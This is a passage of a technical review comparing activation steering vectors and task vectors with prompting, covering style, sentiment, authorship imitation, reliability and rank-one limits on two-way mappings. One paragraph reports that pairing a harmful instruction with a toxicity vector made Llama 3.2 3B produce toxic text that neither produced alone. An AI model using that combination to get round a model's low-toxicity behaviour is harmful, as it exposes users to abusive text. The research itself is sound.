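Konen and colleagues also tried an older, more compute-intensive method from *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (Subramani, Suresh and Peters, 2022). For each sentence, this method searches for a vector that makes the model write exactly that sentence. Adding the average difference between the vectors for positive and negative sentences then changes the sentiment. In GPT-2, "the desserts were very bland" stayed the same at strength 1 and became "the desserts were very tasty" at 1.5. In the other direction, "the taste is excellent!" became a repetitive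 string about a bitter taste at 1.5 and "the taste is unpleasant" at 2.

Subramani and colleagues compared their results with those of models built for rewriting text. They did not compare them with a prompt, which a model as small as theirs would hardly have followed. In Alpaca, searching for vectors took about 100 to 150 hours per collection of texts, while recording activations took at most 8 hours. The vectors found by searching also steered less strongly than those from recorded activations.

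### What 190 readers noticed

The 2024 results depend on automatic classifiers. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) collected more than 7,000 ratings from 190 readers to find out whether people notice the change. They excluded another 37 people who failed a test of recognising emotions in text or finished suspiciously fast.

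An uncensored version of Llama 3 8B answered 19 prompts, this time with vectors added at every layer. For each prompt, it wrote one text for every combination of six emotions and eight vector strengths, from 0 to 0.35 in steps of 0.05. Ten people rated the 48 texts for one prompt from 0 to 7 on each of the six emotions and on comprehensibility. The table shows the average rating for the emotion the vector was meant to produce.

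| Emotion | Strength 0 | Strength 0.35 | Correlation with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 | 0.985 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 | 0.973 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 | 0.813 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 | 0.971 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 | 0.758 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 | 0.157 |

Readers clearly noticed the steering for every emotion except surprise. But for most emotions, comprehensibility began to fall at strengths between about 0.15 and 0.2, so the high ratings at 0.35 come from texts that were already harder to understand. Diallo and colleagues consider about 0.15 a good compromise. Stronger steering didn't always produce more of the emotion, as the rating for joy reached 4.63 at a strength of 0.30 and then declined.

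The correlations are weaker evidence for using classifiers than they seem. Each compares only eight pairs of averages, and if both averages rise with steering strength, they will correlate even if readers and the classifier disagree about individual texts. Readers also perceived more sadness in texts steered towards fear, a side effect the classifier mostly did not detect.

Diallo and colleagues ran no prompt baseline. They object that prompts lack a numerical control of intensity, but they never showed their readers responses to prompts such as "write with slight disgust" or "write with extreme disgust". Their study shows that people notice steering, but not whether an instruction would have worked as well.

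### Prompt and vector on the same summaries

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) made the broadest direct comparison, using summaries from 13 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. For each property, they averaged the activation differences between 100 pairs of texts and added this average to the model's activations while it summarised an article. For the prompt baseline, they added an instruction to encourage or discourage the same property.

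These are the average scores for the smallest Llama model on news articles. A higher readability score means more complex language, and the encouraging prompt was an instruction to use simple language.

| Property | Vector, −2 | Vector, −1 | Discouraging prompt | Neutral prompt | Encouraging prompt | Vector, 1 | Vector, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | −0.55 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
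| Readability | 6.69 | 6.52 | 7.19 | 6.00 | 5.00 | 4.94 | 5.40 |
| Toxicity | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

At strength 1, the vector roughly matches the prompt. At strength 2, it affects sentiment far more than the prompt does, but the prompt is still the best way to make the language more complex.

The extra control reduces accuracy. Under strong steering towards positive sentiment, models sometimes added good news that wasn't in the article. A comparable error on the example sentence would be to report that the plan had saved money. Steering for readability led to fewer invented facts, presumably because text can be simplified without changing its facts. Prompting had a negligible effect on the quality of the summaries.

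The vector's advantage over prompting also shrank as models got larger. Both methods worked better in larger models, but prompting improved more and became about as effective as the vector. If this trend continues, vectors will have the smallest advantage for style in the most capable models, which are much stronger than any in these tests.

Combining a prompt with a vector gave the strongest control. In Gemma 3 12B, an instruction plus a vector at strength 0.5 moved average sentiment to about 0.5, while the vector alone reached that level at a strength of about 1.5. Braun and colleagues found that the combination gave the best balance between control and text quality at moderate strengths. At high strengths, adding the prompt made the damage to quality worse.

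The study couldn't test whether vectors reduce toxicity, because the summaries contained almost none to begin with. When the goal was to increase toxicity, neither prompting nor the vector alone produced much toxic text until the vector was strong enough to ruin the output. In Llama 3.2 3B, combining them produced toxic text at moderate vector strengths. So a model that produces little toxic text when given only a harmful instruction or only a harmful vector may still produce it when given both.

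*Style-Specific Neurons for Steering LLMs in Text Style Transfer* (2024) also found a benefit from steering in a large model, though by adjusting individual neurons instead of adding a vector. In Llama 3 70B, style accuracy rose in all 12 transfer directions, by about 1 to 10 percentage points over the unaltered model. For rewriting between toxic and neutral text, it rose from 48.6% to 57.3% in one direction and from 30.6% to 33.1% in the other. For formality, it rose from 81.5% to 83.8% in one direction and from 11.7% to 16.3% in the other. Both versions of the model presumably had the same instruction, so these figures show what internal steering adds to a prompt.

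### Imitating one author

A personal writing style is harder to describe in an instruction than politeness is, so vectors should have an advantage. *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (Tran, Bao and Carpuat, 2026) compared four prompts with three kinds of vector for rewriting a text in another author's style, given a sample of that author's writing.

In their own method, Tran and colleagues prompt the model to rewrite the sample with one feature reversed, for example replacing figurative language with literal language. The difference between the activations for the sample and for the rewrite gives a vector for that feature. They merge the vectors for tone, perspective, structure and figurative language, and then search for a suitable strength for each input.

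The table gives results for Qwen3 4B on Reddit posts. LUAR and StyleCAV are automatic measures of stylistic similarity. Overlap is the proportion of wording shared with the author's sample, and length is relative to the text being rewritten.

| Method | LUAR | StyleCAV | Meaning | Overlap | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to imitate the sample | 0.770 | 0.737 | 0.607 | 0.411 | 14.3 |
| Prompt that first describes the style | 0.651 | 0.527 | 0.699 | 0.084 | 13.0 |
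| Prompt that first analyses the register | 0.653 | 0.533 | 0.796 | 0.074 | 25.6 |
| Prompt that lists stylistic features | 0.653 | 0.478 | 0.662 | 0.113 | 17.3 |
| Style vector by the 2024 recipe | 0.651 | 0.512 | 0.729 | 0.057 | 2.2 |
| One vector for the whole style | 0.660 | 0.655 | 0.770 | 0.045 | 1.6 |
| Merged vectors for four features | 0.665 | 0.678 | 0.821 | 0.044 | 1.3 |

The simplest prompt has the highest style scores because the model copies phrases from the sample. If that prompt is excluded, the 2024 recipe is no better than prompting, and the merged vectors score highest on both style and meaning. Their lead in style is tiny on LUAR and much larger on StyleCAV.

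The prompt results are doubtful because rewrites 13 to 26 times as long as the original probably add a lot of new material, which a better prompt might have prevented. On long-form writing, where the prompts produced texts of more reasonable length, the register prompt preserved meaning better than the merged vectors (0.926 against 0.863). The merged vectors still matched the style better, with a LUAR score of 0.674 against 0.649.

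Tran and colleagues also tested formality on its own. They report that their vectors beat the prompts there too, but in their conclusion they expect the advantage to disappear when a style has only one dimension. Their human judges compared the merged vectors only with a model trained for style transfer, so this study also lacks a human comparison of vectors with prompts.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

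Braun and colleagues also counted how often steering had the opposite of its intended effect in their study of unreliable steering vectors. They used the chat version of Llama 2 7B and 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. They built each vector from 250 training examples and tested it on 500 others. For each test question, they measured how much the vector raised the model's score for the answer showing the behaviour relative to the other answer.

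This difference fell for about a third of the questions. The proportion ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour, so the least reliable vectors had the opposite of the intended effect on half the questions.

Disagreement among the training pairs, which is also a sign of a weak vector, can explain these reversals. Suppose two pairs give the activation differences (1, 0) and (1, 0), and a third gives (−1, 0). Their average points along (1, 0), so the vector will probably help with inputs like the first two and push inputs like the third in the wrong direction. The cosine similarities between each pair's difference and the vector are 1, 1 and −1, which average only 0.33. In the experiments, fewer inputs moved in the wrong direction when this average was higher.

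Toxicity could easily produce such disagreement. The sentence about the budget becomes polite once an insult is removed, while other sentences need a threat softened or sarcasm replaced with plain criticism, and these changes may not point in the same direction inside the model.

A related warning sign is overlap between the activations of the positive and negative examples. Braun and colleagues found that steering was more reliable for behaviours with less overlap. They projected the activations onto the line between the two group averages, which they placed at 1 and −1. If each group is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.25, the groups hardly overlap. With a standard deviation of 1, about 16% of each group lies on the wrong side of the midpoint.

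More training data doesn't stop steering vectors from moving some questions the wrong way. Vectors from 5 to 30 examples varied widely with the choice of examples, while vectors from 200 or more were almost identical. Yet vectors from 250 examples still moved a third of the questions the wrong way. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis on these experiments, concludes that a single straight direction is often too simple to approximate how the model represents a behaviour.

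The same explanation might apply to surprise, the emotion that readers didn't notice. Diallo and colleagues had 5,839 comments for surprise and only 814 for fear, so a lack of examples can't be the reason. The standard grouping of the labels counts confusion, curiosity and realisation as surprise, and texts expressing these may differ from the rest in several directions. Diallo and colleagues didn't measure how closely those directions agree.

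The one-third figure includes changes too small to alter the model's answer, and it comes from one model tested on multiple-choice questions. The test questions also never included an instruction to show the behaviour, so the study doesn't show how often a prompt would have shifted the model the wrong way on the same questions.

### What each method costs to use

A vector takes up no room in the prompt, which saves a lot of space if it replaces dozens of examples but little if it replaces "please be polite". *Antidistillation is Cheap* (Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) gives a better reason to use one. System prompts in commercial products are already full of safety rules and formatting requirements, and further instructions about style may conflict with them. A developer can switch on a vector for a single request without changing that text. But the vector can still override what the prompt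 asks for, as the antonym vector did in sentences that called for a synonym.

The more distinctive advantage of a vector is that its strength can be adjusted continuously. Konen and colleagues point out that a prompt can only move in steps, such as from "positive" to "very positive". But a given strength value has no fixed meaning, because the useful range depends on the emotion and on how many layers receive the vector.

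A prompt works on any model that accepts text, including commercial models whose activations users can't access. Changing "polite" to "polite but brief" in a prompt means editing a few words, whereas a vector needs new examples and another search for the right strength. For most changes of tone, it makes sense to try an instruction first, then a few examples if the model refuses or loses the meaning. If the effect is still too weak, a moderate vector is worth adding, though the best evidence for this comes from small models.

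## Two-way mappings that a single vector fails to perform

A politeness vector only has to push text in one direction, but some tasks need opposite changes for different queries. In the prompt "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", the task is to switch each letter's case, so the answer is "d". This is a two-way mapping, which pairs the items of two sets and sends each item to its partner. A model that can change case in either direction must still use the query to determine which change to make.

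Dong, Jiang and colleagues (*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, 2026) used a simplified model to predict that a single vector would fail on two-way mappings, then observed the failure in Llama 7B. They used Hendel and colleagues' task vectors, which are copied from the last arrow of a prompt.

### A vector as one blended demonstration

The prediction depends on a conjecture about what a task vector contains, which the 2025 version of the paper calls the Linear Combination Conjecture. Under this conjecture, a task vector acts as a single demonstration that is a weighted sum of the demonstrations in the original prompt. The version revised for ICLR 2026 renames the conjecture "Task Vectors as Representative Demonstrations" and describes the single demonstration as "distilled from the original ones". The new wording is a little weaker, because a distilled demonstration doesn't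 have to be a weighted sum.

Dong and colleagues support this mathematically using linear transformers, small models whose simplified attention is easier to analyse. Each prompt contains vectors x and y related by a random matrix instead of words, and a blank token replaces the arrow. They proved that the training loss has a critical point, where its gradient is zero, at which the model writes a weighted sum of all the demonstrations into the blank token's state. This doesn't prove that training always ends there, but the errors of the models they trained fit the analysis.

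They also looked for this pattern in a real language model by measuring how strongly the loss depends on each attention weight. Information flowed from the answers to the arrow just before the layer where the task vector works best. Later demonstrations had more weight than earlier ones, as the theory predicts for models in which tokens can attend only to what precedes them.

To see what follows from the conjecture, write the inputs of the demonstrations as the columns of a matrix X and the outputs as the columns of Y. Leaving out constant factors, one layer of the linear model answers a query x with

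prediction = y(1) × (x(1) · x) + … + y(n) × (x(n) · x) = YXᵀx

Each output counts in proportion to how well its input matches the query. Now replace the demonstrations with a task vector. If b is the list of weights in the blend, the vector holds one input, Xb, and one output, Yb. The sum then has only one term:

prediction = (Yb) × (Xb · x) = Wx, where W = (Yb)(Xb)ᵀ

Because Xb · x is a single number, every prediction is a multiple of the same vector, Yb. A matrix with this property has rank one. The query can only change the prediction's length or reverse its sign.

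Suppose "a" is (1, 0), "A" is (0, 1), and the two demonstrations are "a → A" and "A → a". Together, the demonstrations give the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), which correctly swaps the letters. An even blend, with weights of ½, makes the single input and the single output both (½, ½). The resulting W sends either letter to (¼, ¼), which is equally close to both letters. If all the weight is on the first demonstration, W sends "a" to "A" but sends "A" to (0, 0).

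### Which pairs a rank-one map can swap

No other choice of weights helps, because a rank-one matrix W can send a nonzero vector x to a nonzero vector y and y back to x only if y = x or y = −x, as Dong and colleagues prove.

The proof uses the fact that every rank-one matrix has the form W = pqᵀ. This gives y = Wx = (q · x)p and x = Wy = (q · y)p, so x and y are both multiples of p. W multiplies any multiple of p by the number c = q · p, so y = cx and x = cy, which gives x = c²x. Because x isn't zero, c is 1 or −1, so y is x or −x. Conversely, W = xxᵀ/|x|² works when y = x, and its negative works when y = −x.

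In the example with two letters, the columns of W are its outputs for (1, 0) and (0, 1), so they must be (0, 1) and (1, 0). Neither column is a multiple of the other, so W has rank two. If the partner of (1, 0) were (−1, 0) instead, a rank-one matrix with −1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere would swap them.

### Results in both directions

Dong and colleagues tested Llama 7B on prompts with ten demonstrations. They ran most mappings in each direction separately, then with both directions mixed in one prompt. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

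| Mapping | Forward: demonstrations | Forward: vector | Backward: demonstrations | Backward: vector | Mixed: demonstrations | Mixed: vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower and upper case | 100 | 91 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 55 |
| English and French | 83 | 84 | 82 | 70 | 54 | 35 |
| English and Italian | 84 | 78 | 82 | 74 | 70 | 47 |
| English and Spanish | 92 | 88 | 89 | 75 | 64 | 43 |
| "go" and "going" | 99 | 95 | 100 | 97 | 80 | 41 |
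| "go" and "went" | 98 | 91 | 99 | 96 | 52 | 33 |
| "go" and "gone" | 82 | 82 | 94 | 65 | 55 | 33 |
| Singular and plural | 88 | 78 | 94 | 89 | 76 | 51 |
| Antonyms | 89 | 83 | – | – | 83 | 73 |
| Copying a letter | – | – | – | – | 100 | 98 |

Changing a letter's case gives the clearest result. The vector scores 91% in one direction and 99% in the other, but only 55% when both are mixed. Demonstrations still give 100% in the mixed case. With the vector, the model can name the right letter but doesn't reliably choose between uppercase and lowercase.

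Results on the other mappings are harder to interpret because in-context learning gets worse too. When the prompt mixes "go → went" with "went → go", demonstrations give 52% accuracy, about half of what they give when every example runs in the same direction. Even with ten demonstrations, the model seems to choose the direction little better than chance, so the vector's 33% is weak evidence of a limit specific to vectors. The "going" and plural mappings are better evidence, since the vector reaches only 41% and 51% on them while demonstrations still reach 80% and 76%.

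On average, accuracy drops about as much as it would if the model guessed which direction to apply. If a vector made the model apply one direction to every query, and half the queries came from each side, accuracy on the mixed task should be half the average accuracy in the two directions. For changing case, that is half of 95%, or 47.5%. Averaged over the first eight mappings in the table, this estimate is 42%, the same as the vector's actual average on the mixed tasks, though it is off by up to 14 points for individual mappings.

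This could happen in two ways. The vector might blend both directions, as the conjecture implies, and so not specify which one to apply. Or it might contain the direction that suited the dummy query. For example, a vector recorded after "D →" may already hold a signal to answer in lower case, which would raise accuracy on "F" and lower it on "f". Total accuracy can't distinguish between these explanations. Comparing accuracy on test queries from the same side of the mapping as the dummy query with accuracy on queries from the other side could, since only the second explanation predicts a difference.

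Dong and colleagues see the two exceptions, copying and antonyms, as the two cases their proposition allows, with y = x for copying and y = −x for antonyms. But the proposition is about a single pair. The rank-one matrix that copies (1, 0) sends (0, 1) to zero, so a rank-one matrix could copy the whole alphabet only if the vectors for all the letters lay on one line. For antonyms, the vectors for "big", "small", "hot" and "cold" would also all have to lie on one line. Antonyms are also probably not negatives of each other inside a model, because words such as "hot" and "cold" appear in similar contexts and tend to have similar vectors.

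A simpler explanation is that neither task requires choosing a direction. "Repeat the letter" and "give the opposite" are the right instructions for every query in their respective tasks, so a vector that identifies the task is sufficient.

### Antonyms and the days of the week

In 2023, Todd and colleagues used antonyms to reject the simple account that a function vector is a constant offset between words. If adding an offset v turned "big" into "small" and adding it again turned "small" back into "big", then 2v = 0, so v would have to be zero. The same argument works for longer cycles. Seven steps forward from Sunday lead back to Sunday, so an offset v for "next day" would give 7v = 0, and v would again have to be zero.

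One test used vectors for "next item" and "previous item". The demonstrations mixed days, months and letters, which form cycles, with numbers and Roman numerals, which don't. When the query was at the end of a cycle, GPT-J without a vector or demonstrations usually repeated it, answering "January" with "January". With the previous-item vector, it answered "January" with "December" and "Monday" with "Sunday".

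This argument doesn't contradict the rank-one proposition, because the two exclude different kinds of map. An offset adds the same vector to every input, so it can't turn x into −x and also −x into x, but a rank-one matrix can. So antonyms can rule out constant offsets and still be an exception that Dong and colleagues allow.

The two groups disagree about what the success on antonyms means. Todd and colleagues see it as evidence that the vector triggers a nonlinear computation in later layers, while in the rank-one account, antonyms are simple enough for a linear map.

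The days of the week are a bigger problem for the rank-one account. By the same reasoning as in the proof, a rank-one map would multiply every day's vector by the same number c. Seven steps return to the starting day, so c⁷ = 1. The only real solution is c = 1, which would give all seven days the same vector. For the twelve months, c could also be −1, which allows only two different vectors. Yet the next-item vector substantially improved accuracy in GPT-J and all three sizes of Llama 2.

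Those were function vectors, while the conjecture is about task vectors. But Dong and colleagues' own tests suggest the same conclusion. Their six algorithmic tasks include naming the next letter and naming the previous letter, and Llama 13B averages 86% across the six with a task vector. The average couldn't be that high if the vector failed on both letter tasks.

### Why naming capitals works at all

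Taken literally, the rank-one account would also rule out most one-way tasks. If W maps every country to a multiple of one vector, the outputs for France and Italy can differ only in the size and sign of that multiple. Changing the size leaves the ranking of possible next words the same, and changing the sign reverses it, so the model could give at most two different answers across all countries.

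Real task vectors can produce far more than one or two answers. On four kinds of factual task, including capitals, a vector raised Llama 13B's accuracy from 7% to 69%. In *Rules Amortize, Pairings Don't*, Jhingran (2026) trained fixed vectors for GPT-2 Large on eight one-way tasks, such as turning "go" into "went" or "dogs" into "dog". These vectors scored 45% to 82% on word pairs not used in training, which would be impossible if each could produce only one or two answers.

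Dong and colleagues suggest that real models use an algorithm similar to that of linear transformers and so have the same limits, but they acknowledge that linear transformers and artificial tasks may not capture the complexity of real models. They also tested task vectors in linear transformers only on problems whose true matrix has rank one. A single demonstration can give the model everything it needs to solve such problems, so the test doesn't explain how a language model produces many capitals from one vector.

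The most likely reason is that the language model has already learned the capitals and only has to identify which existing ability to use. A linear transformer has to learn the whole mapping from the prompt, because each prompt uses a new random matrix. For a language model, one demonstration such as "France → Paris" is often enough. On the four factual tasks, a single demonstration gave Llama 13B 69.5% accuracy, almost the same as the vector's 68.8%.

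A vector could therefore act roughly like one demonstration even if the rank-one limit doesn't apply to language models. This would still explain the failure on two-way mappings, because the demonstration "a → A" fits "write in upper case" as well as "change the case", and a blend of "a → A" with "B → b" may not indicate any direction.

Other evidence on what the vectors contain is mixed. Dong and colleagues point out that if a vector holds a weighted sum of answers, converting it directly into words should give typical answers. The capital vector in GPT-J fits this prediction, as its top words were "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid". But Todd and colleagues' antonym vector gave words that describe the task, such as "counterpart" and "negate", and their French vector gave meaningless fragments.

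A vector that favoured capitals in general could also be enough for many countries, because the query already makes words related to that country more likely. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) give some support for this in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, where they found that later layers transform an injected vector in a largely linear way, rotating it towards words relevant to the task. If the effect were completely linear and the same for every query, the vector would raise the scores of the same words each time. It could then favour capitals over other words, but it couldn't favour upper case after one query and lower case after the next. Raising the same scores each time can't be the whole mechanism, however, because the capital vector in GPT-J favoured the capital of the particular country in the query.

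### Tasks that fail without a choice of direction

A vector can fail even when one rule covers every query. Reversing a sequence is its own inverse, like giving an antonym, so it requires no choice of direction. But when Xiong and colleagues tested task vectors on Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on reversal was only 6%, compared with 48% when the model was given eight demonstrations. The vector reached 88% on writing text in upper case.

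The difference seems to come from where in the prompt the model uses the information. In Qwen3 4B, Xiong and colleagues found that the effect of demonstrations on upper-casing depended almost entirely on the fixed parts of the prompt, such as the label before the answer. Reversal also depended heavily on changes at the query tokens, which a vector inserted at the last token doesn't affect.

A single vector can also do poorly on antonyms. In GPT-2 Large, Jhingran's trained vector scored 42% on antonyms, while ten demonstrations scored 70%. Jhingran attributes this to antonyms being arbitrary pairs, whereas adding or removing a word ending follows a rule. Dong and colleagues' vectors came much closer to in-context learning on antonyms, but in a model about nine times as large. GPT-2 also did poorly with vectors that were extracted rather than trained. These scored at most 10% on every task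 Jhingran tried, including one-way changes of tense that Llama 7B handled well.

Training a vector can remove some of the limits of extracting one. In GPT-2 Large, demonstrations worked well for turning the present tense into the past (82%) but badly for the reverse (18%). Jhingran's trained vectors scored 65% and 62% respectively. The model could therefore turn the past tense into the present much better than it did with demonstrations, and a vector extracted from those demonstrations would probably not have captured this ability. In Llama 3.1 8B, Yang and colleagues also found that trained vectors beat extracted ones at every layer, averaged over seven datasets that included capitals and antonyms.

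Neither study trained a single vector on both directions of a mapping. That would be the best test of whether the failure comes from how the vector is extracted or from using only one vector. The linear theory predicts that even the best possible vector would fail. But if later layers can carry out "change the case" as a single operation, training might find a vector that triggers it.

### Several vectors in one prompt

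Dong and colleagues proposed inserting several vectors as a remedy. If each vector acts as one demonstration, several together should support a map of higher rank. The usual method replaces only the state of the last arrow. Their version starts from a prompt with a few demonstrations and replaces the state of every arrow. A prompt with four demonstrations has five arrows, one in each demonstration and one after the query, so it receives five vectors, each extracted from a different prompt.

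The table shows the average accuracy of Llama 13B on the two-way mappings, in per cent.

| Demonstrations in the prompt | No vector | Vector at the last arrow | Vectors at all arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3 | 50.7 | – |
| 1 | 44.8 | 60.4 | 61.8 |
| 2 | 56.5 | 62.4 | 64.5 |
| 3 | 62.2 | 66.5 | 68.1 |
| 4 | 67.2 | 70.4 | 72.5 |

The extra vectors add only 1.3 to 2.1 points. In Pythia 12B, another open model, they add less than one point, which in most cases is smaller than the variation between runs. On one-way tasks they sometimes lower accuracy slightly.

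The first two columns of results are more informative because they show roughly how many demonstrations one vector can replace. Two demonstrations with a vector give 62.4%, about the same as the 62.2% for three demonstrations without a vector. Three demonstrations with a vector give 66.5%, close to the 67.2% for four without a vector. With no demonstrations or only one, adding the vector helps somewhat more than adding another demonstration. The results for Pythia are similar. The conjecture therefore holds fairly well as a rule of thumb on two-way mappings.

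A vector helps more on one-way changes of word form. With a vector and no demonstrations, Llama 13B scores 85%, about the same as with three demonstrations. This counts against a strict reading of the conjecture, although a blend of ten demonstrations could well be more useful than one chosen at random. Dong and colleagues also report results from the best layer for each vector, which slightly favours the vectors in these comparisons.

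If low rank were the main obstacle, several vectors should have helped much more, since swapping the two letters in the earlier example requires only rank two. Dong and colleagues attribute the small gains to the last arrow, which has the most influence because only it can draw on the whole prompt. As evidence, they cite Hendel and colleagues' finding that a vector placed there can override conflicting demonstrations. The vectors may also be similar blends that add little to one another, because they all come from prompts that mix both directions. A vector from an upper-case prompt and one from a lower-case prompt would differ more, but the experiments didn't include this combination.

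The gain from even a single vector shrinks as the prompt gets longer, from 16 points with one demonstration to 3 points with four. In Yang and colleagues' tests with eight demonstrations, extracted vectors no longer improved accuracy. The remedy also needs demonstrations in the prompt, so it loses much of the benefit of shorter prompts that makes vectors attractive. A vector computed for each query could avoid this loss, since the query determines which direction of the mapping is right.

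## One vector or several across 3,096 everyday tasks

In the previous experiments, researchers chose the tasks by hand, and most have short answers such as "small" or "Paris". Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2026), in *One Task Vector is not Enough*, tested task vectors on 3,096 tasks of the kind people give to chatbots, such as rewriting a sentence or sorting a list. A single vector worked well on only a small share of them.

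### From one instruction to 30 examples

The tasks come from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions with sample inputs and outputs, written by an older OpenAI model. In one entry, the instruction is to write a sentence with a hyperbole, the input is "The house was very old", and the output is "The house was older than the hills". Tikhonov and colleagues used the model Qwen 2.5 72B to pick the instructions that allow at least 30 clearly different inputs and have checkable answers. It rejected a question about the largest city on a continent because there are too few continents, and a request for a good restaurant near an address partly because "good" is subjective. For each remaining instruction, Qwen 2.5 72B or the larger Qwen3 235B wrote at least 30 new pairs in the same style.

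Each trial uses eight pairs from one task. Six are demonstrations, the seventh supplies a dummy query and the eighth is the test. Tikhonov and colleagues copy the task vector from the dummy query's arrow to the test input's arrow, as Hendel and colleagues did. The model then writes its whole answer without further intervention. They run ten trials per task.

The prompts seem to contain only the pairs, not the instruction. Without a vector, Llama 3 8B continued "World Cup football results" with "A list of the", although the task was to name the topic. The vector therefore has to supply everything about the task, including the names of the possible topics.

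Many of these tasks have no single right answer, so a language model marked each output from 0 to 10 for format (whether it was the right kind of answer) and again for correctness. An output that labels a fact as an opinion gets a high format mark but a low correctness mark, and one that repeats the input gets 0 for correctness. On a sample of 50 outputs, a person's marks agreed closely with the language model's. An average mark can't be read as an accuracy, because a 3 could come from three perfect answers in ten or from ten poor ones.

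### Layers and types of task

The vector worked best at layer 15 of 32 in Llama 3 8B and at layer 24 of 36 in Qwen3 8B. The method makes a peak between the first and last layers likely. In the first layers, the arrow's state contains little information from the demonstrations, so copying it changes little. After the last layer, the state already determines the next token, so copying it would make the model begin the answer to the dummy query. Even at the peak, Llama's average correctness was below 3 out of 10.

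Tikhonov and colleagues grouped the tasks by the first word of the instruction and plotted correctness by layer for 15 groups. Correctness rose clearly at the best layer for "convert", "classify" and "analyze" tasks. It was about the same at every layer for "edit" and "describe" tasks, so choosing the best layer helped these groups least. In Llama, no group reached an average correctness of 5.

Format marks were consistently higher than correctness marks. Tikhonov and colleagues suggest that the model may have represented the need to choose a class but not what the classes meant. The scoring also contributes to the gap, because a wrong label still earns a high format mark, while right answers in the wrong format are rare.

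To find the tasks that vectors suit, they calculated two differences for each task:

gain = mark with the vector − mark for the query alone

shortfall = mark with demonstrations − mark with the vector

A vector is useful when the gain is large and the shortfall is small, as in the first three examples below. The last two examples have a small gain and a large shortfall.

| Task and input | Query alone | Vector | Demonstrations |
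|---|---|---|---|
| Make imperative: "It's crucial to save water." | "Saving water is crucial." | "Save water." | "Save water." |
| Name the topic: "World Cup football results" | "A list of the" | "Sports" | "Sports" |
| Translate a sentence about a novel into French | An English paraphrase | A French sentence about "ce livre" | A French sentence about "le roman" |
| Categorize by type: "Banana, Pen, Shark" | "Banana, Shark, Pen" | The three words in several orders | "Banana: Fruit, Pen: Writing Instrument, Shark: Animal" |
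| Label the parts of speech in a sentence | The sentence unchanged | The sentence unchanged | Each word with a label |

The first word of an instruction is evidently only a rough guide to whether a vector will help. Tasks beginning with "analyze" were among the groups that gained most, but the vector did not improve the part-of-speech task, which begins with that word. The operation a task requires matters more. In Qwen, the successes were single-step changes, such as turning a statement into a question, while the failures needed several steps, such as sorting a list or classifying several items.

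Length can't be the main obstacle, because the vector produced a whole French sentence. A more likely explanation is that the first word gives the model more information about how to continue in some tasks than in others. Once the model has written "Ce", more French is the natural continuation. In the two failures, a correct answer begins with the same word as a copy of the input ("Banana" or the first word of the sentence), so the model can't infer from that word whether to perform the task or copy the input.

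### One car, token by token

Tikhonov and colleagues suspected that tasks with several steps need several vectors. They tested this with advertisements for cars, from which Llama had to extract three facts in a fixed format. For a gray Mercedes in Vancouver, the right answer is

`{"color":"gray","city":"Vancouver","model":"AMG GT"}`

The prompt for extracting vectors had seven examples, and the answer in the last one was

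`{"color":"green","city":"Berlin","model":"F8"}`

At each step of the Mercedes answer, they replaced the current token's state at layer 15 with the state of one token from the Berlin example and checked whether the model wrote the right next token. They tried every token in the Berlin example's answer and the arrow before it. The table leaves out punctuation inside the answer and the later parts of names.

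| Right next token | Without a vector | With the arrow's state | State that gives the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening brace | Wrong | Wrong | None |
| "color" | Wrong | Wrong | Opening brace |
| "gray" | Wrong | Wrong | Colon after "color" |
| "city" | Wrong | Wrong | Comma after "green" |
| "V" (Vancouver) | Right | Wrong | Colon after "city" |
| "model" | Wrong | Wrong | Comma after "Berlin" |
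| "AM" (AMG) | Right | Wrong | Colon after "model" |

Inserting the arrow's state, the usual task vector, recovers no part of the answer. Inserting the state of the colon after "color" recovers only "gray" from the words in the table. In the Berlin example, that colon came before "green", so its state must hold something like "give this car's colour" rather than the finished answer. Tikhonov and colleagues call such a state a sub-task vector. The model completed "Vancouver" from "V" when no state was inserted, but failed to do so with any of the inserted states.

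They then measured the average probability of the right token over 100 pairs of prompts and test cars.

| Right token | Without a vector | Vector at the arrow | Sub-task vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| The car's colour | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| The car's city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| The car's model | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

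The rows for the field names are weak evidence of sub-tasks. "Color" follows the opening brace in every example, so the brace's state may just contain that word. The colour, city and car model differ between advertisements, so the language model has to find them in the new one. The rise from 0.02 to 0.61 for the colour is therefore the most convincing result.

### The vector, its position or the model's ability

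Lack of ability can't explain these failures, because Llama finds the right colour, city and model once it has a suitable vector, and it handles the items in "Banana, Pen, Shark" correctly after demonstrations.

The vector's position is harder to rule out as an explanation. In the test with 100 pairs, a sub-task vector acts right before the token it has to produce, while the usual vector acts once, at the arrow, up to a dozen tokens earlier. The comparison therefore changes both the vector's content and its position. In the Mercedes test, the arrow's state failed even in positions where other states worked, so at least in that example, the vector lacked the information. In an earlier version of the study, Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025) noted that the first useful state was at the opening brace, and suggested that the model forms each part of the task close to where it needs it.

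This doesn't rule out a single vector that could produce the whole answer, because they extracted their vectors and didn't train any. They also didn't try to repair an everyday failure such as "Banana, Pen, Shark" with sub-task vectors. That would be harder because it requires deciding which token of an old answer corresponds to the current token of the new one. The match is obvious when there are three fields in a fixed order, but it usually isn't in free text.

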